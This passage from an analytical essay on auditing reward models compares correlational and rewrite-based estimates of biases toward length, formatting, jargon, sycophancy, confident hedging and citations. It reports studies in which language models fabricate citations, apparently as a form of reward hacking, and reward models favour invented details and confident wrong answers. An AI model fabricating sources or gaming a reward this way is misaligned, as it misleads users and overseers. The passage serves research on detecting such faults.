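A discarded explanation is usually still a bad explanation, because a behaviour that both responses share can't account for the difference in their scores. GPT-4o often named such behaviours. An LLM judge rated each set of three explanations from 0 to 2 for how well it distinguished the responses, and scored a set below 2 if any explanation also fitted the lower-scoring response. The averages of 1.28 to 1.34 imply that at least a third of the sets scored below 2. But a declined edit leaves open whether the reward model responds to the behaviour, so the failure rate of 62% to 65% doesn't mean that reward models ignored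 that share of the behaviours GPT-4o named.

He and colleagues also trained smaller language models to produce explanations that would pass both tests. With the same editing procedure, explanations from the best of these models passed both 48.4% of the time for FsfairX, 41.4% for Skywork and 45.3% for RM-Mistral. Some of GPT-4o's failures must therefore come from its choice of explanations, though the training may also have favoured behaviours that are easy to edit. Even after this training, more than half of the explanations failed at least one test.

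Wang and colleagues used rewrites to select their candidate biases, but some of these also failed a later test. On new prompts, only 10 of the 17 candidates that had done well in two earlier stages met the full standard, which required a significant preference by the reward model and a significant dislike by an LLM judge.

### Attributes that never appear in the sample

If no response in a dataset has an attribute, the average reward of responses with that attribute is undefined, and so is the attribute's association with reward. The scores would be the same whether the reward model added five points for the attribute or subtracted five.

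Rare attributes are almost as hard to study. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 responses, of which two have the attribute, and the attribute raises the reward by a full standard deviation. With only two such responses, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 1.4 standard deviations either way. An auditor would probably report no significant association, even though the effect is large. Such a result is hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports how many responses had the attribute.

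The preference for triple spacing that Wang and colleagues found is an example, because language models hardly ever put three spaces between words. They started with responses from several open models and asked a language model what the higher-scoring responses had in common. One response happened to contain a typo, which led to the suggestion that the reward model favoured spelling mistakes.

That suggestion had the wrong sign, since adding spelling mistakes lowered the reward by 0.40 points on average. But the search then tried variations on its candidates. Repeated words lowered the reward by 0.76, while extra spaces between words raised it by 0.91. Without that one typo, this run of the search might never have tried spacing.

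Rewriting solves part of this problem, because it can create responses with an attribute that ordinary responses lack. But someone or something has to propose the attribute first, and proposals drawn from ordinary responses will tend to leave it out.

### Are the claims wrong, or the rewrites?

None of these claims relied on responses designed to isolate the attribute. Reddit users who wrote longer answers may also have known more, and the judges' own wrong answers came from questions that were hard for them. The responses in the pairs given to GPT-4o differed in many ways at once. Where an attribute never appeared, the scores contained no information about its effect. The claims also often sounded plausible, which made it easier to accept an association as an explanation.

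Defenders of the original claims could object that rewriting is unreliable too. If a rewrite fails to change the attribute properly, or damages the response, the estimated effect may be further from the truth than the association was. This objection is strong in some cases and weak in others.

It is strongest for helpfulness in the RATE experiment. The appendix prints eight randomly chosen HelpSteer responses with their rewrites, and seven of the originals are helpful. Rewriting those seven to be unhelpful lowered their average reward by 0.038. Rewriting them again to be helpful didn't raise the average, though it should have restored most of the loss. One original summarised a conversation about treatments for anxiety and scored 0.164. Its unhelpful rewrite was "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. The second rewrite, meant to be helpful again, asked the user for more details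 and scored 0.040.

RATE compares only the last two versions, so its estimate of helpfulness's effect is slightly negative in this example. The same thing happened to the list of songs described earlier. RATE's smaller estimate for helpfulness is weak evidence that the simple comparison overstated the effect, since part of the gap probably comes from rewrites that couldn't restore what the first edit removed.

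A bad rewrite can also hide an effect that the simple comparison had already understated. One reviewer gave a film "a 2 instead of a 1" and called it the worst ever. GPT-4o made the review positive by changing "worst" to "best" but kept the rating, and the reward fell from 0.088 to 0.078, possibly because the review now contradicted itself. Errors like this would lower RATE's estimate of the effect of positive sentiment, so the true effect may be even further from the simple difference than RATE's estimate is.

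For the maths solutions, the main worry is that the language model introduced mistakes while expanding them. The researchers describe verifying the original solutions but not the verbose ones. If a solution spoiled in this way wins half of its comparisons with the other wrong solution, the language model would have had to spoil about 30% of the solutions to explain the drop in accuracy for Skywork-Llama-8B, 40% for each of the Skywork-Qwen models and 80% for AllenAI's model.

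All the reward models scored the same texts, so these rates can't all be right. Even if spoiled solutions lost every comparison, the rate would have to be 31% to explain AllenAI's drop. That seems high for a model that was given a correct solution and told to keep the answer. Some mistakes are likely, so the true penalties for verbosity may be smaller than the table suggests, but mistakes are unlikely to explain all of AllenAI's drop.

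Some of the evidence against simple comparisons doesn't depend on rewriting. In the HelpSteer experiment described earlier, Reber and colleagues shifted the simple difference just by selecting different original responses, so faulty rewrites can't have caused the change.

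## When do correlational and interventional estimates agree?

An association between an attribute and the reward can be accurate even though nobody edited a response to obtain it. The omitted-variable formula shows when to expect this. Let K stand for everything that other properties add to the slope:

association = b + K, where K = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …

As before, b is the attribute's effect, each c is the reward model's response to another property, and each d is that property's link with the attribute in the dataset.

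The association equals the effect only if K is zero. This happens if every d is zero, meaning that the attribute is unrelated to everything else the reward model responds to, or if the contributions cancel. Suppose long answers are more often correct, which adds 1.0 to the slope for length, but also more often drift off topic, which subtracts 1.0. The slope then equals the effect, but only by coincidence. In another dataset where length is just as strongly linked to correctness but long answers don't drift off topic more often, the slope would be too high by 1.0.

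If the attribute affects some responses more than others, an association free of confounding equals the attribute's average effect on the responses that have it (the ATT). It equals the average effect across all responses (the ATE) only if the ATT is the same as the average effect on responses without the attribute (the ATU).

### Sign, size and ranking

Many diagnoses remain valid despite some confounding. To find out whether padding raises or lowers the reward, an auditor needs only the sign of the effect. The association has the right sign if K has the same sign as b, whatever its size, or if K has the opposite sign but is smaller in magnitude.

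An auditor who suspects thirty biases but has time to test only five needs to rank them by effect size. Correlational estimates give the right ranking if the differences in K between attributes are too small to reverse the differences in b. Comparing a reward model's preference for lists with that of an earlier version requires the size of the effect in each model.

A right answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a right answer to the others. In this invented example, K is 0.5 for every attribute in dataset A, but 0, 0.5 and 0.1 for the attributes in dataset B.

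| Attribute | Effect | Association in dataset A | Association in dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +0.6 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| Length | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Jargon | −0.2 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

Dataset A gives the right ranking, but every size is wrong and jargon has the wrong sign. Dataset B gives three correct signs but puts length above lists.

The ranking of attributes by effect size also depends on the units. Adding 100 words may change the reward less than adding a list, while adding 500 words may change it more. Measuring each attribute in standard deviations makes the units look comparable, but the standard deviation of length depends on which responses the auditor collected.

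### Data in which little else varies

The most reliable way to make K zero is to assign the attribute at random. An auditor could flip a coin for each prompt to decide whether to ask a language model for a list or for prose. The two groups of responses would then come from similar prompts and the same model, so the difference in average reward would estimate the effect of asking for a list.

The auditor should compare the answers by the instruction given, even if the model sometimes did not follow it. Grouping them by the format the model used could reintroduce confounding, because the model may fail to follow the instruction mainly on certain kinds of question. The instruction may also have indirect effects, for example if the model leaves out explanations when it writes lists.

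An auditor working with existing responses can balance the dataset instead. In the HelpSteer experiment described earlier, Reber and colleagues started with 1,287 responses in each combination of helpful or unhelpful and complex or simple, so complexity could not initially confound the association between helpfulness and reward. But HelpSteer's annotators also rated correctness, coherence and verbosity, and balancing complexity does not control for those.

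The two estimates can also be fairly close when all the answers come from one model responding to one prompt, since such answers usually differ less in quality than answers from different models do. However, K depends on how much quality changes per unit of length, and this ratio need not be smaller. If the answers differ by only 50 words, but those words add as much accuracy as 50 extra words do across models, the slope is just as misleading.

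### Five attributes in controlled pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they took 78 questions about language-processing research from an existing dataset and generated 22 more.

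GPT-4o answered each question and rewrote the answer to exaggerate the attribute. It then rewrote that version to remove the attribute. These two rewrites form the counterfactual pair, as in RATE. Because the process starts by adding the attribute, it estimates something close to the ATU.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid participants judged the pairs for four of the attributes, while the researchers judged those for vagueness because the questions needed expertise. Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference collection, and three LLM evaluators (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also judged the pairs.

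The study uses two measures. Let Mᵢ be 1 if the model prefers the exaggerated version in pair i and 0 otherwise, and let Hᵢ be the same for the human majority. Over N pairs,

skew = (1/N) Σ Mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |Mᵢ − Hᵢ|

Skew is the share of pairs in which the model scores the exaggerated version higher, and miscalibration is the share in which its ranking differs from people's. Skew measures how consistent a preference is, not how large, so a reward model that added 0.01 points for lists in every pair would have a skew of 100%.

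The reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did, and disagreed with the majority in only 12.6%. They chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, so they did not favour jargon on average, but people chose it in only 20.9%. They chose the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs. For both jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

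Reward models and people can have similar skews and still disagree on many pairs. The reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, or slightly less, but often in different pairs, so they disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs. Average miscalibration across all five attributes was 39.4%. The LLM evaluators chose the sycophantic version much more often, in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

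Some of the miscalibration reflects disagreement among the human raters. The study's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three raters guessing at random between two answers would average 75%, or about 71% if they also chose "tie" a third of the time. The raters in the study scored 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. The majorities still clearly preferred shorter answers, but individual verdicts were so mixed that even a good reward model would often have disagreed with the majority.

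The edits also have flaws. In the printed example of vagueness, the specific answer is ordinary prose, while the vague one has a series of labelled points, such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications". The reward models scored structured answers higher, so the added structure could account for part of their apparent preference for vagueness.

### The same preferences in natural pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated each attribute with people's choices in the controlled pairs and in 2,500 natural pairs from the Skywork training data. The correlations in the two sets were similar for length, vagueness and sycophancy. The correlation for structure was substantially higher in the controlled pairs, and the one for jargon was lower.

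The choices behind these correlations differ from those in the controlled pairs in two ways. When only one answer in a natural pair was structured, people preferred it 65.5% of the time, compared with roughly 90% in the controlled pairs, so the natural data showed the right direction but understated the preference. When only one answer contained jargon, people preferred it 54.4% of the time in natural pairs and 20.9% in controlled ones, so the direction of the preference reversed.

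Confounding could explain the reversal if technical terms in natural answers tend to come with real expertise. Adding the terms to an existing answer makes it harder to read without adding expertise. The researchers suggest another explanation, that people judging an attribute notice it more when it is isolated.

The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the questions, answers, judges and amount of jargon all differed. One of the study's sample edits turns "healthy blood pressure" into "hemodynamic homeostasis", which is probably more extreme than the jargon in most natural answers labelled as containing it. The Skywork collection also includes OffsetBias, a dataset designed to counteract biases in evaluators, so its correlations may not reflect what people ordinarily choose.

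The samples also differ greatly in size. For a correlation near zero, the 95% margin of error is about 0.04 with 2,500 pairs but about 0.2 with 100. Correlations described as "little changed" could therefore differ by more than the average human correlation in the controlled pairs, which was 0.12 in magnitude (−0.12).

Most importantly for audits, this comparison uses human preferences. The study correlates the reward models' preferences with the attributes only in the controlled pairs, where the average correlation was +0.36, so it can't show whether a reward model's scores on natural responses would have led to the same diagnosis.

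### Bold text, lists and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, come closer to such a comparison. Their observational data are counts of how often six kinds of formatting appeared in the preferred and rejected responses of several preference datasets. For a controlled test, they collected responses from seven open language models and removed one kind of formatting from each response, making 200 pairs per format. They then measured how often a reward model or judge preferred the formatted version, counting ties as half a win.

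Zhang and colleagues' evidence about people is all observational. In votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.61% of preferred responses contained bold text, compared with 4.54% of rejected ones. For lists, the figures were 38.84% and 31.67%. But the preferred responses were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160, and may have been better in other ways. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people have a format bias, but these counts alone can't establish that. The controlled pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues support the conclusion for lists. Neither study added or removed bold text to test how people react to it.

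Both kinds of evidence are available for GPT-4. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, bold text appeared in 42.76% of preferred responses and 16.78% of rejected ones. In the controlled test, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version 89.5% of the time. The two kinds of evidence agree in sign for all six formats but not in ranking. Lists had the third-largest ratio of preferred to rejected responses in the AlpacaEval counts, but the lowest win rate in the controlled test.

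Two other models, FsfairX and Zephyr, allow a comparison between the formatting in their training data and their later preferences. FsfairX is a reward model. Zephyr is a chatbot trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Zephyr's "reward" for a response is log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), which measures how much more likely that training made the response. An affirmative opening is a phrase such as "Sure, here are".

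| Format | FsfairX training data, preferred / rejected | FsfairX win rate | Zephyr training data, preferred / rejected | Zephyr win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2.40% / 1.74% | 95.5% | 3.15% / 2.62% | 37.5% |
| List | 14.99% / 10.77% | 68.5% | 34.52% / 27.88% | 50% or 82% |
| Link | 2.15% / 1.89% | 64.5% | 3.17% / 2.32% | 58% |
| Affirmative opening | 5.58% / 5.19% | 59.5% | 10.94% / 11.73% | 21% |
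| Exclamation mark | 15.41% / 15.93% | 28.5% | 22.50% / 23.96% | 72% |
| Emoji | 0.49% / 0.61% | 15% | 1.08% / 1.00% | 26.5% |

For every format, FsfairX's preference has the same direction as the imbalance in its training data. Ranking the formats by their ratio of preferred to rejected responses also gives nearly the same order as ranking them by win rate, with only bold text and lists swapped. However, the sizes of the preferences don't track the sizes of the imbalances. Bold text and lists both have a ratio of about 1.4, but their win rates are 95.5% and 68.5%. Exclamation marks are only very slightly less common in the preferred responses, but FsfairX penalizes them strongly.

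Zhang and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that Zephyr's preferences are also consistent with its training data. Zephyr favored responses without bold text and with exclamation marks, but in the training data, bold text was more common in preferred responses and exclamation marks were less common. Its preference on emojis was also the opposite of the pattern in the data, although that difference in the data is small enough to be chance. The paper gives two win rates for lists, 50% in its main results and 82% in its detailed results, and only the higher one would match the training data.

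Zephyr's unusual reward may be part of the reason. It adds up a contribution from every token, so deleting an emoji or a bold marker changes the format and also removes a term from the sum.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues created an association that came only from the format. They removed all pairs containing bold text or lists from a dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. This model preferred bold text in 57.5% of the controlled pairs and lists in 51%. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so even the result for bold text is barely distinguishable from no preference.

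They then added pairs that were identical except for the format and labelled the formatted version as preferred. When these pairs made up only 0.7% of the data, the win rates rose to 88% for bold text and 77.5% for lists. Only the format could explain the labels in the added pairs, so if the model learned anything from them, the association in the training data and the effect on the reward had to have the same direction.

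### How many associations survive an intervention?

There is no good estimate of this share for reward models. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) offers one for text classifiers, which face a similar problem. It used a language model to propose surface patterns, such as negation words, and kept those that predicted the correct label in two separate parts of the training data. Another language model then edited each pattern out of some texts while preserving the meaning, to test whether the classifier's prediction changed.

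The results varied widely. For classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, 9 of 10 patterns affected the predictions of the model BERT, and 6 of 10 affected those of RoBERTa, a similar but stronger model. On two sets of film reviews, none of the 13 patterns tested affected BERT's judgement of sentiment.

Strong correlations did not reliably correspond to interventional effects. In the film reviews, the odds of a particular label were about five times higher, on average, when a pattern was present. In the sentence task, the odds were ten times higher when one sentence contained "always" or "every" and the other contained "never" or "no", but this pattern had no clear effect on either model.

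In the film reviews, a word like "awful" predicts a negative label because it expresses a negative opinion. If an editor replaces it with other words that express the same opinion, the classifier's prediction should not change.

The figure of 9 out of 10 may be too high for individual patterns. When a text contained several patterns, the editor usually removed them together, so a pattern with no effect could pass the test if another pattern in the text had one. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their estimates are upper bounds for this reason.

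They also searched RewardBench2 for patterns and report recovering known reward model biases. But they didn't test any reward model, so these are patterns in the benchmark's labels. The strongest was apologetic refusals on safety questions, with an odds ratio of 161. Refusing is often the right answer to such questions, so this pattern is weak evidence of bias.

### Checks on an association

An auditor can first check whether the association changes with the mix of responses. For any labelled confounder, the auditor only needs to resample the responses, as Reber and colleagues did. A sample in which the attribute and the confounder are unrelated gives an estimate without that confounder's influence.

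An auditor can check for confounders that nobody has labelled by comparing a feature's coefficient across datasets from different sources. In research on human preferences, the coefficient for citation count varies widely, from 0.209 in *Search Arena* to 0.039 in *SciArena* (2025), where researchers compare chatbots' answers to scientific questions. *SciArena* gives both chatbots the same source material and removes most formatting, so their answers differ in fewer ways. But its voters are also experts, which could equally explain the smaller coefficient.

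The adjusted analysis by Hou and colleagues used 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and also controlled for which chatbots wrote the answers. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in citation count was associated with a 3.5-point lower chance of winning. Among four LLM judges given the same pairs, the change ranged from no clear difference to a 12.8-point drop. Even the sign of such an association is unreliable evidence for an auditor.

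Citing a wider variety of sources was associated with a higher chance of winning, both for people (1.8 points) and for all four judges (5.2 to 7.5 points). This makes it a better candidate for an editing experiment, although a wider variety of sources could also be a sign of better research.

The correlation between length and score usually has the same sign across datasets, but its size varies. The coefficient for length was 0.141 in *SciArena*, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 on three other platforms. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of LLM judges in medicine, also compared answers to the same question scored by the same judge, and adjusted for which model wrote them. After this adjustment, answers twice as long scored 0.59 points higher on one dataset and 0.68 to 1.23 points higher on the other.

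Such consistency rules out some explanations, such as longer answers coming from better models, but it can't rule out a confounder that is present everywhere. For example, longer medical answers may cover more of what a patient needs in every dataset. Instability doesn't prove confounding either, since an attribute can have different effects on different tasks. If lists help with instructions and hurt in casual conversation, their association with reward will depend on the mix of prompts even without confounding.

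When a regression includes many attributes, the auditor should also check whether the data can separate their effects. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) estimated how 24 features predicted human preferences in 15,000 comparisons. The correlations between the estimates were mostly weaker than 0.3. The main exception was the correlation between explicit and implicit agreement with the user, which are hard to tell apart. Weak correlations mean that the estimate for one listed feature is unlikely to reflect the effect of another, but a feature missing from the list could still confound any of them.

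An auditor can also calculate how much confounding it would take to explain the whole association:

required d = association / c

Suppose long answers score 0.8 points more than short ones, and a good answer is worth 2 points more than a poor one. Quality could explain the whole association only if good answers were 40 percentage points more common among long answers. Labelling 100 long and 100 short answers would estimate the actual difference to within about 14 percentage points. If it turned out to be 5 percentage points, quality would probably explain only a small part of the association, though other properties would need their own calculation.

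These checks are most useful when rewriting is impractical or unreliable. Otherwise, a small editing experiment is usually more informative. At the price Reber and colleagues paid, rewriting 100 film reviews twice would cost about 25 cents. But a sample of that size can detect only fairly consistent preferences. If the reward model scored the edited version higher in 60 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 50% to 70%.

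## Does an interventional effect show that the reward model is biased?

A well-run editing experiment shows how a reward model responds to a change. Whether that response is a bias depends on how the score should respond. Few people would object if the reward rose by 1.5 because someone added a missing step to a proof, but most would object if three paragraphs of padding raised it by the same amount.

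Let Δ be the change in reward that an edit causes, and let Δ* be the change it should cause. Then

bias = Δ − Δ*

For a worthless attribute, such as an extra space between words, Δ* is zero or negative, so any positive effect is a bias. This is probably why people often use "effect" and "bias" interchangeably. But inserting a false statement into an answer should lower the reward, so Δ* is negative. If the reward stays the same, the reward model has a serious fault even though the effect is zero.

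Experiments on the reward model can measure Δ but not Δ*. Researchers have based Δ* on whether the answer is correct, on what people prefer, and on what a stronger language model prefers.

### What correctness requires of a hedge

*One Bias After Another* uses correctness. It proposes that a reward model capable of a task should rank four versions of an answer like this:

correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong

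A wrong answer without a hedge ranks last because it gives the reader no warning. Under this standard, a hedge may lower the reward of a correct answer but must not lower the reward of a wrong one.

A reward model that favors a confident tone in correct answers and penalizes it in wrong ones can still encourage honest doubt, because authors don't know in advance which of their answers are right. Suppose a confident tone adds 0.5 to the reward of correct answers and subtracts 1.5 from that of wrong ones. An author who is right with probability p gains 0.5p − 1.5(1 − p) on average by sounding confident. That is positive only if p is above 75%, so a less certain author gets more reward on average by hedging, despite losing some when the answer happens to be right.

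The earlier reward R = 2Q + 0.5C, which adds 0.5 for confidence whether or not the answer is good, fails this standard in only one place. If good means correct and every answer is either confident or hedged, a confident correct answer scores 2.5, a hedged correct answer 2.0, a hedged wrong answer 0 and a confident wrong answer 0.5. The last two are in the wrong order, since the hedged wrong answer should score higher. The 0.5 effect of confidence is therefore a fault when the answer is wrong, though it is acceptable when the answer is correct.

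To test real reward models, the researchers used about 27,000 questions from four collections covering school maths, common sense and general knowledge. The last column of the table averages over all four collections, and the other columns show results for MMLU, the largest. Both win rates should be close to 100%.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong answer | Fall in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged |
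|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.6% | 46.0% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 30.9% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 55.6% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 56.8% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 46.3% | 27.1 points |

The last column averages 22.6 points, the figure given earlier. DeBERTa's accuracy falls the least, but it had little to lose, because its results imply that it chose the correct answer only about half the time even without the hedge.

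Under the standard, a hedge may lower a correct answer's reward, but not below the reward for an unhedged wrong answer. In 15 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question collection, the hedged correct answer scored lower than the unhedged wrong one more than half the time.

The results for wrong answers are worse. In 19 of the 20 combinations, the reward model usually preferred the unhedged version of the wrong answer. The exception was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, a collection of factual questions, where it preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time.

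A reward model that can't identify the right answer can't be expected to treat right and wrong answers differently, but it could at least penalise hedging less on such questions. The questions were therefore split by whether each reward model had ranked the right answer above the wrong one. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time when its ranking was right and 98.6% when it was wrong, so its penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether it could identify the right answer. For AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, the figures were 84.6% and 23.5%, so the dependence can be strong.

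The researchers examined a similar question using stated confidence. They recorded whether each reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, and whether it then preferred that answer with "low", "medium" or "high" confidence added. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.001 for DeBERTa to 0.350 for Skywork-Llama-8B. It measures whether a reward model favours high confidence more on questions it can answer, and for most of these models the correlation is weak. This doesn't quite test the researchers' own rule that high confidence should be preferred only if the answer is right, because they describe adding the labels to correct answers.

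### Why one average effect can hide the fault

An audit that reports one average effect of confidence combines right answers with wrong ones. Here are four invented reward models:

| Effect of confidence on right answers | Effect on wrong answers | Average if half the answers are right | Average if 80% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
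| +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

On a dataset where half the answers are right, the first three reward models all have an average effect of zero, although the first does exactly what it should and the third does the opposite. On the other dataset, the first has an average effect of +0.3, so an auditor might report it as biased towards confidence. Estimating the effect separately for right and wrong answers solves this problem.

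Hedges also help readers most when they mark errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to only those turns where an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns barely changed (79% to 74%). In another condition, the hedges were based on the AI's own uncertainty, and 13 of the 42 hedged turns were correct. Acceptance fell by 15.8 points on the wrong turns that were hedged and by 18.4 points on correct turns, though neither change was statistically significant.

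The correctness standard works only for tasks where someone knows the right answer. *One Bias After Another* acknowledges that most of its tests are limited to such tasks. Correctness can't determine, for example, how much a list should add to the reward of a travel plan.

### When people share the fault

For questions of taste, the obvious standard is what people prefer. Bharadwaj and colleagues' measures, skew and miscalibration, compare a reward model's judgements with people's. But people can make the same mistakes as the reward model, partly because reward models learn from human choices.

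Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by changing how assertive answers were. They gave language models a hidden instruction to respond either authoritatively and persuasively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors in the answers, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Because the instruction might change the true number of errors, the researchers also checked a subset of 300 answers themselves. These are the shares of answers marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

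| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, while the researchers found the most there. The researchers' percentages match 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But chance is unlikely to explain why the crowdworkers' error rate for assertive answers was 2.2% and the researchers' was 24.6%.

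The assertive and cautious answers differed in more than tone, because the models wrote new answers instead of editing old ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. These differences affect comparisons between the rows. Within each row, though, the crowdworkers and researchers judged the same kind of answer, and the crowdworkers missed far more errors when the tone was assertive.

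Another test by Hosking and colleagues suggests that people's overall impression of an answer affects how they judge its facts. Raters were sometimes shown an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less accurate, yet raters marked them as containing more factual errors, even though they were told to judge the facts regardless of the request.

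Overall ratings weren't a good check on accuracy either. In a regression of 1-to-5 quality scores on ten types of error, refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors had a much smaller weight. Assertiveness correlated with perceived quality at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this could mean assertive answers seem better or that better answers seem more assertive. The hidden instructions give some evidence for the first explanation, since cautious answers were rated lowest and assertive ones were rated slightly higher than usual.

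A reward model that matched these crowdworkers perfectly would have a miscalibration of zero but would still score confident errors too highly. Agreement with people is evidence against bias only if those people can judge the property in question.

It also matters whose preferences are used. When three experts reviewed 100 of the votes in *Search Arena*, they agreed with the original user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers don't treat the disagreements as user error, because only the user knows what they wanted.

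Norms for confidence vary between languages too. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty or doubt in Japanese weakened the claim, while 80% of those in Mandarin strengthened it. It also found that people relied too heavily on the models' answers across languages. A tone that is ordinary in one language might seem evasive in another, so an audit with English-speaking raters may set the wrong standard for other languages.

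### A stronger model as the judge

Human judgements are also expensive, so Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their place. They define R(A) as the average change in reward when a rewriter adds attribute A, and J(A) as the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A, counting ties as half. The attribute is a bias if

R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5

In other words, the reward model favours the attribute and the judge does not.

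This definition lets a computer search for biases. The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as requests for medical advice or help with Python code, and had language models generate prompts for each. In each round of the search described earlier, they measured R and J for every candidate and varied only those with the best combinations of high reward and low judge preference. The search began with about 64 candidates and had 10 after five rounds. The researchers tested these on new prompts, then removed duplicates and candidates they didn't think people would object to.

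The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B. The 17 attributes that reached the final test came from seven topics. The table shows five of them, plus one that the researchers wrote themselves. Ranges cover the results from the three rewriters.

| Added attribute | Topic | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three spaces between words | Opinions on politics | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Quotation from a named official or agency, without a citation | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8% to 18% |
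| Invented details | Made-up events | +2.52 | 15.6% |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17% to 26% |
| Sentence on "what would change my view" | Opinions on politics | +1.71 to +3.08 | 33% to 59% |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python code | +0.88 to +0.96 | 50% |

The quotations are a clear fault. In one pair, the original answer said it couldn't provide information about a newspaper's publication history, and the rewriter added a denial from an invented editor-in-chief named Jane Doe. This led the researchers to test invented details more generally, and they found an even larger effect.

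Three of the 17 attributes significantly raised the reward, but the judge showed no significant preference against them. One is the closing phrase "Hope this helps!", which isn't a bias under the definition because the judge showed no preference either way.

This definition seems too lenient. If a judge is indifferent between two answers, their rewards should be about equal. A difference of 0.9 means the reward model predicts a 71% chance that a judge will prefer the version with the stock phrase. The definition covers attributes that the reward model favours and the judge dislikes, but not favoured attributes that the judge considers worthless.

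The judge's verdict can also be debatable. One user asked for confirmation that aircraft trails were a cover for a plan to control the population, and the original response was a brief refusal. The rewriter added a suggestion that the user speak to a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress. Some readers would find this considerate and others condescending. The judge usually preferred the version without it, but that alone doesn't show that the reward model is wrong.

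Effects can also vary by topic, as they did with correctness. On a broad mixture of 512 prompts, turning an answer into a list changed the reward by only 0.02 on average. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it raised the reward by 2.30. An auditor who tested only the broad mixture would miss this preference. The preference may not be a fault, though, since instructions are often easier to follow as numbered steps.

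Triple spacing raised the reward in 13 of the 20 topics and lowered it in seven. The effect ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. The average effect, with topics weighted equally, was only about +0.07, so an audit that pooled the topics would probably have missed this fault.

A search based on disagreement can't find faults that the reward model and the judge share. If both favour an attribute, J(A) is above 0.5 and the search discards it. Sycophancy is a plausible example, since the LLM evaluators that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the sycophantic answer much more often than people did.

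### Sound and invented citations

By the correctness standard, adding a sound source to a claim should raise the score, because a reader can then check the claim, but adding an invented source should not. As with confidence, the right effect depends on more than whether the attribute is present.

An auditor could score the same answer in four versions: with no citation, with a real source that supports the claim, with a real source about something else, and with an invented source. Comparing answers only by whether they have a citation would average the effects of whichever kinds of sources the rewriter supplied. A language model that can't search the web may invent many of its sources.

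Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, included 300 questions that no existing source could answer, so any citation in a reply had to be fabricated. Across the study's 900 questions, language models fabricated citations at a rate of 56.7% after the training that turns them into assistants, compared with 4.8% before it. Naboulsi also trained a preference model that could use only surface features of citations and could not check whether the sources existed. It preferred answers from the assistant-trained models 86% of the time, and a comparison at equal citation counts showed that it was rewarding the number of citations. This shows how an evaluator that never checks sources could reward fabrication, but it isn't an audit of a reward model in actual use.

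People's responses seem to depend partly on whether they can judge the sources. Unlike the users in *Search Arena*, the researchers voting in *SciArena* clearly preferred citations that were relevant and supported the claim. Hou and colleagues analysed a smaller set of 169 comparisons, in which expert judges also tended to reject answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. These findings are associations, and the platforms differ in other ways, but the findings suggest an auditor should use judges who know the subject and can open the sources.

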